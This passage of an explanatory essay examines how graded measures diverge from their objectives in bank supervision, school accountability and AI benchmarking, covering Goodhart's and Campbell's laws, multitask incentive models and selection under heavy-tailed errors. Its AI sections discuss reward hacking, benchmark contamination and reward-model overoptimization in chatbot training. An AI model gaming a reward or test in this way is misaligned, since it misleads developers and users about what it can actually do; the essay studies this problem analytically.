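# How Grades Come Apart from What They Are Meant to Measure: Banks, Schools, Hospitals and AI Systems

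## Grades, proxies and objectives

A graded evaluation is an assessment that produces a score, rank or rating and has consequences for whoever receives it. Bank supervisors, education departments, hospital regulators and researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems all run such evaluations. They usually cannot directly observe what they want to know, such as whether a bank would survive the next recession, how much a school's pupils have learned, or whether an AI model will be useful and safe once the public has it. So they grade something they can observe and rely on it being correlated with what they want to know. Economists, education researchers and computer scientists have all studied what happens when that correlation breaks down.

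The *rater* assigns a grade to the *rated party*, which may be an institution, a company or an AI model. The *objective* is what the rater wants from the rated party, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable criterion that determines the grade in place of the objective. *Gaming* is any action that raises the grade but isn't intended to serve the objective.

Most proxies leave something out. The philosopher Sven Neth calls these "subset proxies". A test of reading and mathematics, for example, covers only part of what a school teaches. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that a proxy can also cover everything that matters but weigh it crudely, for instance by giving every part equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. Or a proxy can be something separate from the objective that correlates with it, as when an inspector counts the books in a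 school library because well-stocked schools tend to have good readers.

### A bank rating, a school grade and a benchmark score

US bank supervisors give each commercial bank and savings institution a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and then assign a composite rating on the same scale. Under the Federal Reserve's *Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (1996), they may weight some components more heavily than others, depending on the bank, and may consider any factor that bears significantly on its soundness, so the composite is not an average of the components. They also give management special consideration. In May 2026, regulators proposed ending that special consideration, according to Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial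 Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*.

A bank with a composite rating of 1 has only minor weaknesses, and a bank rated 2 is fundamentally sound but has moderate ones. A bank rated 3 needs more than normal supervision, though failure appears unlikely. At 4, failure is a distinct possibility if the bank does not resolve its problems. A bank rated 5 is highly likely to fail and needs immediate outside help.

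*Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?* (Bergin and Stiroh, 2021) starts from the fact that a bank can comply with every written rule and still behave unsafely. Supervisors therefore have to use judgement, and they have considerable power over private firms when they do. Ratings discipline that judgement by requiring examiners to reach conclusions that other examiners can compare across banks and over time, and they also communicate it. The uniform scale dates from the end of the 1970s, after a run of bank failures and complaints that the federal agencies differed over which banks needed special attention. The stated audience was at first Congress, the public and the other agencies, and only later explicitly included the banks' own managers.

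A bank's directors and senior managers see its rating, though the public does not, and they have reason to care about it. Bergin and Stiroh list the consequences as of 2021. Smaller banks with a 1 or 2 could go eighteen months between examinations instead of twelve. Banks with worse ratings paid more for deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve would consider a takeover application from an organisation with a composite 3 only in very limited circumstances, and a 4 or 5 brought limits on severance payments to executives.

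Some of these consequences restrict the activity that worries the supervisor. Others are general penalties. For example, a bank with weak controls in one business may lose permission to expand in another, which encourages its managers to fix the controls. General penalties create a strong incentive, but they also give managers a reason to care about the rating itself, apart from the weakness behind it. Bergin and Stiroh observe that the consequences have grown over the decades, and they wonder whether ratings are now under more pressure than their designers intended.

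School accountability grades are more public. A government, in the United States usually a state education department, grades each school largely on its pupils' standardised test results. Some systems also count pupils' progress from year to year, attendance or graduation. The department publishes the grade, often as a letter from A to F. Parents use it to choose a school or a neighbourhood, and a school with repeated low grades may face outside intervention, new management or closure.

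An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A university group, a company or a non-profit organisation writes the tasks. Often a model's developer runs the benchmark and publishes the score, which makes the developer partly its own rater. No authority penalises a low score, but customers, investors and other researchers compare scores, and developers use them to decide which version of a model to keep. A score can mislead because of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the model's training data, which can be unintentional. It can also mislead because of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

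### Four situations that look alike

People who complain that a grade has failed may mean any of four things. The grade may be noisy, falling above or below the objective by chance, for instance because the year group was small or several strong pupils were ill on the day of the test. It may also measure the wrong thing from the start, for instance if it mostly reflects how educated the parents are. Both problems can occur without anyone changing their behaviour.

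The other two situations arise in response to the grading. *Score inflation* occurs when the grade rises more than the objective improves. *Degradation* occurs when efforts to raise the grade cause the objective to fall, as can happen when a school spends less time on what the test leaves out.

The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that pupils' true learning can be measured on the same 100-point scale as the grade, and that each school's learning would have stayed at its "before" level without any grading.

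| School | Situation | Grade before | Grade after | Learning before | Learning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grade holds up | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| B | Noisy grade | 60 | 67 | 60 | 60 |
| C | Noisy grade | 60 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| D | Wrong measure from the start | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| E | Score inflation | 60 | 75 | 60 | 63 |
| F | Degradation | 60 | 75 | 60 | 54 |

Schools E and F have the same grades in both years, so a rater can't tell them apart from the grades alone. School B on its own would look like a mild case of inflation. Chance becomes the more likely explanation only when the rater also sees School C and other schools scattered in both directions.

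Inflation can also accompany real improvement. School E's pupils did learn more, although 12 of the 15 points are inflation. Readers should discount a grade inflated in this way, but the grading may still be worth having. School F's grade is inflated too, but its pupils are worse off, and the school would have been better off without grading. Noise and poorly chosen tests have different remedies: a rater can reduce noise by averaging over several years, and can replace a test that measures the wrong thing.

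People also confuse falling short of what was possible with ending up worse than before. In Neth's toy example, two goods, happiness and beauty, count equally and compete for the same limited resources. The best feasible total is about 6.6, with the two in balance. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25. That is a slight gain for a world that started with 2 units of each good, but a loss for one that started with 3 of each. Neth calls the gap between the result and the best feasible outcome "ideal proxy loss", and the gap between the result and the starting point "actual proxy loss". Both worlds have the same ideal loss, about 2.4, but only the second has an actual loss. Similarly, the complaint that a school test ignores music establishes at most an ideal loss. Showing that the test made education worse would require a comparison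 with education before the test.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that when an authority leans on an observed statistical pattern to control something, the pattern "will tend to collapse".

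Charles Goodhart, a British economist, meant his law as a throwaway line, and by his own account he based it on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. He also makes a point that later users of the law often miss. The people under control have a reason to adjust their behaviour to the target. But the authority that set the target also wants to announce success and may ignore manipulation it notices, so raters can contribute to score inflation.

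Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating public programmes, arrived at a similar idea in the same decade from crime figures and school tests. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The first effect is close to score inflation and the second to degradation, so Campbell's law covers something that Goodhart's remark does not. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal.

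One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where outside contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind and earned fees based on the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended themselves by arguing that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal, in effect denying that the test was a proxy for any other objective. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

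The wording most people know today, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which examined the spread of audit in British universities.

She makes a stronger claim than Goodhart did in Sydney. He said that statistical relationships tend to collapse when an authority tries to use them as levers, while she extends the point to any measure and allows no exceptions. A version from Goodhart's 1984 book, which *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) reproduces, also drops the "tend to", but her claim is still broader in scope. Taken literally, the popular wording means that School A in the table cannot exist.

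Theorists who have tried to make Goodhart's law precise have generally stopped claiming that it always holds. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes formal work that aims to separate cases where optimising a proxy helps the intended goal from cases where it does harm. Goodhart himself later co-wrote *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models the damage as a matter of degree. In this model, people who face a prediction formula can alter their own data at a cost. If that cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights that the formula puts on the data, so the bias is small when those weights are small.

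The general law does not settle particular cases, such as bank ratings. Bergin and Stiroh cite the law's popular wording and ask whether banks will game their ratings if they care a great deal about them and know a great deal about how examiners reach them. They think the examiners' judgement, the breadth of the assessment and the confidentiality of ratings may all protect against this, but they leave open how well these protections work.

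### Why degradation is hard to prove

To show degradation, a researcher needs both a measure of the objective that is independent of the grade and a way to know what would have happened without the grading.

Campbell had no independent measure to check police clearance rates against. These rates are the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers could raise them by not recording complaints, and outsiders could hardly detect this because nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

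The need for a comparison is clearer if we drop the table's assumption that learning would have stayed the same without grading. Suppose a large local employer closed, and learning in School F would have fallen to 50 without grading. Then grading helped by 4 points, even though learning fell by 6. Or suppose School E had just adopted a better reading curriculum that would have raised learning to 68 without grading. Its pupils reached only 63, so grading lowered their learning by 5 points compared with what it would have been, even though their learning rose that year.

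The two problems are hard to separate for banks. A composite rating of 4 means that a bank could fail unless it fixes its problems, and the rating triggers measures to make the bank fix them. If the bank survives, the rating may have been too harsh, or the measures may have worked.

An independent measure can come from a *second test*, which is another measure of the same objective that the rated party had no reason to prepare for. It can also come from records kept for other purposes, such as death registers and lists of failed banks. The comparison can come from randomised trials, controlled experiments on AI models or, less reliably, similar institutions that were never graded this way.

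## Theory of effort: why rated parties shift work toward what is scored

Grading a school can lower its pupils' learning even if all its staff are honest and hard-working. Teachers have limited time, and the grade makes an hour on tested material more rewarding than an hour on anything else.

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the American management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations whose rewards discouraged the behaviour they wanted. Universities hoped that professors would teach well but promoted them mainly for their publications. Kerr urged organisations to reward the behaviour they hoped for. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that the mismatch can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve contradictory goals at once. Neither paper offered a way to calculate when rewarding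 A sacrifices more of B than the gain in A is worth, although economists had already built models that do this by the time of the reply.

### The multitask model

Economists used to treat incentive pay mainly as a trade-off between motivation and risk. A worker whose pay depends on results works harder, but some of those results depend on luck, and most people dislike uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, added another problem. When a worker has more than one task, incentive pay also affects how the worker divides time between them.

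They illustrate this with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and finds effort burdensome. The employer benefits from all the tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. Pay is a fixed sum plus a set amount for each unit of measured performance. The same reasoning applies to a school or hospital if we replace pay with the consequences of its grade.

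### A worked example

Suppose that a school's staff put effort a₁ into work that counts towards the grade and effort a₂ into work that doesn't. They get satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either kind, plus a bonus b for each unit of a₁. Their effort costs them

½(a₁² + a₂²) + k·a₁·a₂

The number k represents how strongly the two kinds of work compete. When k is positive, doing more of one makes the other more tiring. The objective is a₁ + w·a₂, so w is how much a unit of unscored work matters relative to a unit of scored work.

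Staff increase each kind of effort until the cost of a little more equals what they get from it:

a₁ + k·a₂ = 1 + b

a₂ + k·a₁ = 1

Solving these equations gives

a₁ = (1 − k + b) / (1 − k²)

a₂ = (1 − k − k·b) / (1 − k²)

The table shows the results for k = 0.5.

| Bonus b | Scored effort a₁ | Unscored effort a₂ | Objective if w = 3 | Objective if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
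| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With w = 3, a bonus of 0.5 doubles scored effort, halves unscored effort and lowers the objective from 2.67 to 2.33. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a visitor who saw teachers working harder and a better grade would probably think the bonus had worked.

With w = 1, the same bonus raises the objective from 1.33 to 1.67, so the school is better off. Some score inflation remains, because scored effort rises by 0.67, twice as much as the objective.

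Whether the bonus does harm depends on both w and k. Each extra unit of bonus raises a₁ by 1/(1 − k²) and lowers a₂ by k/(1 − k²), so the objective changes by

(1 − w·k) / (1 − k²)

This is negative when w > 1/k. With k = 0.5, the bonus does harm if a unit of unscored work matters more than twice as much as a unit of scored work. If the tasks compete less, with k = 0.2, unscored work would have to matter more than five times as much. If k is negative, so that doing one task makes the other easier, the bonus increases both kinds of effort and can't do harm.

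The formula applies only until b = 1, where unscored effort, a₂, reaches zero. A larger bonus then raises the objective again, and with w = 3 the objective returns to 2.67 when b is about 1.67. At that point the staff bear more than five times the original effort cost for the same result.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general version of this condition. Let B₁ and B₂ be the employer's benefits from a little more scored and unscored effort. Let C₁₂ be how much a little more of one effort raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ how much a little more unscored effort raises its own marginal cost. Rewarding the scored task is counterproductive if B₁ < B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. In the example, B₁ = 1, B₂ = w, C₁₂ = k and C₂₂ = 1, so the condition is again w > 1/k.

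Measurement error does not appear in this condition. Noise in the score and the worker's dislike of risk affect how large the best bonus is, but not whether it should be above zero, so a more accurate test of the scored material wouldn't solve the problem. In such a case the employer would ideally penalise scored work, but workers who can lower their measured performance without loss to themselves would do so to escape the penalty. The best bonus can then be zero even for a useful task that the employer measures perfectly.

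### Why a high past correlation is not enough

Past correlation with the objective isn't enough to justify a proxy, though raters often cite it. Suppose staff at three schools get satisfaction worth 0.8, 1 and 1.2 respectively from each unit of effort, with k = 0.5 and w = 3 as before. Without a bonus, the staff at each school divide their effort equally between the two kinds of work, so the objective is exactly four times the scored effort at every school and the correlation is perfect.

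If all three schools then receive a bonus of 0.5, scored effort rises by 0.67 at each school and the objective falls by 0.33. Because every school changes by the same amount, the grade still ranks them correctly and still correlates perfectly with the objective. A rater who rechecked the correlation would not detect that all three schools had become worse.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed contracts that reward something other than the employer's objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. In Baker's analysis, the size of the shortfall depends on how the effect of extra effort on the measure correlates with its effect on the objective, across the circumstances in which the worker has to act.

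Suppose that in the weeks before a test, an extra hour of teaching adds 2 points to pupils' scores and nothing to their learning, because the hour is spent on drilling. In other weeks, an extra hour adds 2 points to learning and nothing to scores. If the two kinds of week are equally common, an extra hour adds 1 point to each on average, so the score looks like a reasonable proxy for learning. But the teacher knows which kind of week it is, so a bonus for scores would lead the teacher to put all the extra hours into the weeks before the test, when they add nothing to learning.

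### Cut-offs

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume a linear contract, in which every unit of measured performance earns the same reward. They justify this with their earlier model, in which the best contract is linear if a worker can watch results accumulate and adjust effort along the way. Under that contract, the worker keeps effort constant regardless of past results.

Many grades turn a continuous measure into a pass or fail, a number of stars or a letter. A small improvement is then worth a great deal near a cutoff and almost nothing elsewhere, so rated parties shift their effort to the cases near a cutoff.

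Suppose a clinic is graded on the share of its patients whose systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) is below 140. Suppose also that an extra appointment lowers a patient's true pressure by 4 points, and that single readings vary around the true level with a standard deviation of 10. For a patient at 142, the appointment raises the chance of a reading below 140 from 42% to 58%. For a patient at 170 it raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.5%, and for a patient at 115 from 99.4% to 99.8%. Seeing the patient at 142 therefore raises the clinic's expected grade far more, although the patient at 170 is in the most danger. Schools have the same incentive to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark.

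If the grade depended on the average reading, each of these appointments would earn the same credit. Cut-offs also increase the reward for small falsifications. A nurse who records 141 as 139 adds one patient to the clinic's count below the cut-off, whereas the same false entry would barely change an average.

A cutoff does less damage if what the grade is meant to measure also changes sharply at that point. If a vaccine protects people well only after the second dose, a grade that counts only fully vaccinated patients encourages staff to focus on those who have had one dose, for whom another appointment does the most good. A cutoff also does less damage if the rated party can't tell exactly where it is. A bank near the border between a composite rating of 2 and 3 has a strong reason to improve slightly, but because examiners use judgement, its managers may not know which improvement would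 be enough.

### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

So far, the staff have known the difference between the score and the objective and have responded to the rewards, but people can also lose sight of that difference. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term *surrogation* for managers acting as though a measure were the thing it is supposed to represent. For instance, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think of the result of a satisfaction survey as satisfaction itself. They explain this with attribute substitution, a theory from psychology in which people who face a hard question answer an easier one without noticing.

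Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. As they predicted, it was most common when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less common when pay depended on several measures of it. Surrogation also persisted after the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when maximising the measure left participants worse off, so a desire for money can't fully explain it.

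Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) found that surrogation could occur when managers merely received a measure, with no pay attached to it. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) suggests that pay makes surrogation worse because people first change their decisions to raise the measure, then come to believe that the measure drives the outcome, perhaps because this belief makes their decisions easier to justify to themselves. In his experiments, people who could explain their decisions in writing distorted them less and surrogated less.

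If surrogation occurs, withdrawing a bonus may not undo its effects. Suppose the staff in the worked example, after some years with a bonus, value unscored effort at 0.75 per unit instead of 1. Once the bonus is withdrawn, they choose a₁ = 0.83 and a₂ = 0.33. With w = 3, the objective is 1.83, lower than it was with the bonus and the original values.

The best-known alleged case of surrogation is Wells Fargo, a US bank whose employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. Michael Harris and Tayler argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2019 that the bank had let a count of products sold to each customer replace its strategy of building long-term relationships. The case is weaker evidence for surrogation than the experiments are, because employees who opened accounts without permission can hardly have thought they were building relationships, and pressure to meet sales targets would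 explain what they did. Surrogation is more plausible for senior managers who took the rising count as proof that the strategy was working. According to NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, which summarises the article, the bank has since replaced its single standard with several customer-focused measures.

### Weaker incentives, separate tasks and more measures

The simplest remedy in the multitask model is to reward the scored task less, or not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful, courteous and helpful. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours and will divide them however the homeowner asks. An hour is equally tiring on any task, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend every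 hour on finishing on time. If a job done without any care is worthless, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus.

This would explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel any agreed deadline.

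In a survey of research on incentives in firms, Prendergast (1999) uses the multitask model to predict more broadly that complex jobs with many opportunities to shift effort should usually have no explicit performance pay. There is also some evidence that workers shift effort as the model implies. Drago and Garvey (1998) found that Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, helped their colleagues less when promotion depended more on individual performance.

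An employer can also protect unscored work by banning activities that compete with it. Many offices forbid personal phone calls during working hours because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of, say, 2% of the working day. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect such rules to be strictest where performance is hardest to measure, and they offer this as an economic explanation for some of the rigidity of bureaucracies. An education department could likewise ban practice tests in lesson time.

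Or the employer can give the worker a stake in what the score leaves out. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, managers of chain-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears much of the loss, so strong short-term incentives are less dangerous.

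If different people do the two tasks, an employer can strongly reward one task without harming the other. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught creative thinking, a bonus for basic skills would not take any of the second teacher's time. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even when two workers are identical, it is best to give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with stronger incentives and more work, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. They admit that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up jobs, since the speed and quality of a piece of work often can't be separated. Separation also helps less when the grade goes to a whole institution, because a head teacher who wants a better grade can still move money and lesson time from creative thinking to basic skills.

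Scoring more of the objective is the most effective remedy in the worked example. A bonus of 0.5 for each unit of both kinds of effort raises a₁ and a₂ to 1, and with w = 3 the objective rises from 2.67 to 4. The experiments by Choi and colleagues also support using several measures. But raters usually leave work unscored because they have no good way to measure it. A crude measure of creative thinking would have its own gaps, and teachers would have a reason to exploit those too. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises the accounting literature that followed Kerr for assuming that measurement and pay are enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants, and for neglecting the other ways companies influence their employees.

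The main objection to weak incentives is that they also reduce real effort. With w = 1 in the worked example, removing the bonus of 0.5 would lower the objective from 1.67 to 1.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that incentives may make people work more than a fixed wage does. Their argument for fixed wages depends on the assumption that workers will do some unscored work without extra pay.

This assumption matters because the bonus that harmed the school with committed staff can help one whose staff care much less about their work. Suppose they get satisfaction worth 0.2 from each unit of effort, with k = 0.5 and w = 3 as before. Without a bonus, they put 0.13 into each kind of work and the objective is 0.53. A bonus of 0.5 eliminates unscored effort but raises scored effort to 0.70, so the objective also rises to 0.70. The school gains because it had so little unscored work to lose. A rater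 deciding how much should depend on a grade therefore needs to know how much unscored work the rated parties were doing before grading began.

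## Theory of optimisation: when a higher proxy means a lower objective

In the multitask model, a grade does harm because staff respond to what it rewards. But a grade can also mislead when nobody is trying to raise their own score. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an AI model, runs a benchmark on each and keeps the version with the highest score. Even if training used no information about the benchmark and the developer wants the best model, the winner's score will probably overstate its quality. In some circumstances, the developer would have got a better model by testing fewer versions.

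*Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone searches, selects or trains for a high proxy score. Picking the best of 100 candidates applies more pressure than picking the best of 10. Training applies pressure by repeatedly adjusting one model to raise its score. Theorists often treat selection and training alike, by asking how good candidates are on average among those whose proxy scores exceed a high cut-off.

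### Four ways the correlation can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure happens because a candidate with a very high proxy probably has an error that raises the proxy, as well as a high objective. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets very tall players who are mostly not the best available.

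*Extremal* failure happens when the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the objective no longer holds. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so measurements near the ground are a poor guide to the wind higher up.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the objective. A chatbot's longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If developers train it to write at length, its answers get longer but no better, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out.

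*Adversarial* failure happens when somebody with other goals exploits the proxy. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only the adversarial variant requires a person or system with its own goals. The regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact proxy, but it is the easiest to correct, since a rater who knows how large the errors usually are can discount high scores accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the objective can change suddenly.

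### Picking the best of many

Suppose each candidate's proxy is its objective plus an error. The objective and the error vary independently across candidates, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The developer picks the candidate with the highest proxy.

| Number of candidates | Average proxy of the pick | Average objective of the pick |
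|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Half of the winner's score is luck, however many candidates are tested. With 100 candidates, the winner has an average objective of about 1.8, whereas a developer who could see the objective directly would get 2.5. Selecting by the proxy is still much better than picking at random, and testing more candidates always raises the winner's average objective.

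The proxy becomes less informative among the top candidates. Its correlation with the objective is 0.71 across all candidates but about 0.30 within the top 1%. A researcher who looked only at the top 1% might conclude that the proxy was no longer useful, even though picking the highest scorer would still be the best policy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign": the correlation among top scorers shrinks towards zero while the objective keeps rising. They show that it also occurs when the errors are correlated with the objective, if both are normally distributed and the objective varies more than the error.

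Now suppose the error comes from a rare exploit instead of a normal distribution. A bug in the scoring program gives 10 extra points to 1% of candidates, chosen at random, and every other candidate's proxy equals their objective.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one has the exploit | Average objective of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.1 |
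| 200 | 87% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 1.5 |

This proxy is perfectly accurate for 99% of candidates, yet a developer who tests 200 of them gets a worse model, on average, than one who tests 10. The 10-point bonus is larger than any realistic difference in quality, so a candidate with the exploit almost always beats those without it. If only one candidate has the exploit, the developer has in effect picked at random.

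With 1,000 candidates, about ten have the exploit. They all get the same 10 points from it, so the best of them wins and the average objective recovers to 1.5, compared with 3.2 without the bug. The developer could also avoid most of the loss by inspecting any winner whose score is implausibly far above the rest, although an exploit worth 3 points would be much harder to spot.

### Rare but very large errors

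Whether very strong selection works depends largely on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With a standard normal distribution, an error above 8 is about 50 billion times less likely than an error above 4. With a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, it is only 8 times less likely. A tail is *heavy* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for power laws. If the error has a heavy tail and the objective doesn't, an extremely high score almost certainly comes from an extremely large error.

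*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several cases in which the error is independent of the objective. In one case, the objective lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. As the developer selects more strictly, the average objective rises, peaks and then falls back to its level without selection.

When raising the cut-off lowers the average objective, the proxy and the objective are negatively correlated among the selected candidates. To pass a high cut-off, a poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one. If the error follows a power law, errors that exceed a higher threshold exceed it by more on average, so the poorer candidates who pass tend to have the highest scores. If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average excess is the same at every threshold, so the correlation drops to zero and the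 average objective levels off instead of falling.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective a rater can safely be when errors have power-law tails. If the proxy and the objective have a correlation of 0.9, the rater should keep at least roughly the top half of candidates. At 0.99, the rater should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If these limits applied to all kinds of error, they would rule out most uses of grades. In the example with normal errors, however, the correlation was only 0.71, and picking the best of 1,000 was still better than picking the best of 100. Strict selection works very well if the objective has a heavier tail than the error.

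If errors are independent of the objective, a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cut-off. The selected group therefore can't be worse on average than candidates picked at random, although too much selection can undo earlier gains.

### The same problem in training

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People judge a sample of answers, and developers build a *reward model* that predicts such judgements. They then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model makes errors, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for departing from the original chatbot. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers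 have changed.

This penalty gives little protection if scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the original chatbot's answers score above any level t (with t at least 1) with probability 1/t². Raising the share of answers that score above 100 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.036. Raising the share that score above 1,000 from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 also adds about 2 points, but the divergence is only 0.006. Training could therefore produce the same gain in average score with an ever smaller penalty by moving further into the tail. If those high scores are errors, the chatbot has not improved, and nearly all its answers are the same as before.

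Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores there are always chatbots with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small penalty. If the heavy tail comes from errors, these chatbots need not be more useful than the original. The theorem does not show that training would find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that it often wouldn't. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the average objective without limit if the error and the objective are independent of each other, both have light tails, and the objective has no upper limit.

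They then examined scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the evidence suggested that the scores had light tails, though one test was ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring text also found nothing extreme enough to defeat the penalty, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

### When the error depends on the objective

Other researchers have nevertheless measured falling quality when they trained hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the independence assumption fails in these cases, because whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse.

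Suppose that candidates with the exploit in the earlier example are also 2 points worse on average, perhaps because they exploit the bug instead of doing the task. Their proxy is still their objective plus 10. The candidate with the highest proxy out of 10 then has an average objective of 1.2, but the one with the highest proxy out of 100 averages −0.17. Picking at random would give −0.02, so selecting from 100 candidates by proxy is slightly worse than picking one at random.

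This kind of failure can happen even when tails are light and the error averages zero. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the objective is standard normal. The proxy has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for candidates whose objective is between −1 and 1, and is exact for everyone else. When the cut-off is very high, nearly everyone who passes is a mediocre candidate with a large positive error. Their average objective stays below 1, however strict the selection.

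El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the average objective falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the objective, so by those two standard checks the proxy would look equally reliable for good and bad candidates. The objective falls because the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates.

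A heavier tail isn't always worse, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which low values of the objective tend to come with large power-law errors, and the average objective falls towards its minimum of zero as the cut-off rises. At very high cut-offs, doubling the cut-off divides the average objective by about 4 if the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x², but by about 16 if the tail is lighter and the chance is proportional to 1/x⁴. Their explanation is that a large error is a stronger sign of a low objective when the tail is lighter.

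El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy was an estimate of the user's satisfaction that assumed too little drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version with the highest proxy scored 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the simulation is too simple to show how real recommendation systems behave, but it shows that picking the version with the highest proxy can give a very bad result even when the proxy correlates well with the objective overall.

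### Omitted features that share a resource

So far the proxy has been the objective plus an error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of the objective. In its model, people care about several features of the world, but limited resources mean that these features can't all keep increasing together. An AI system maximises a proxy that covers only some of them.

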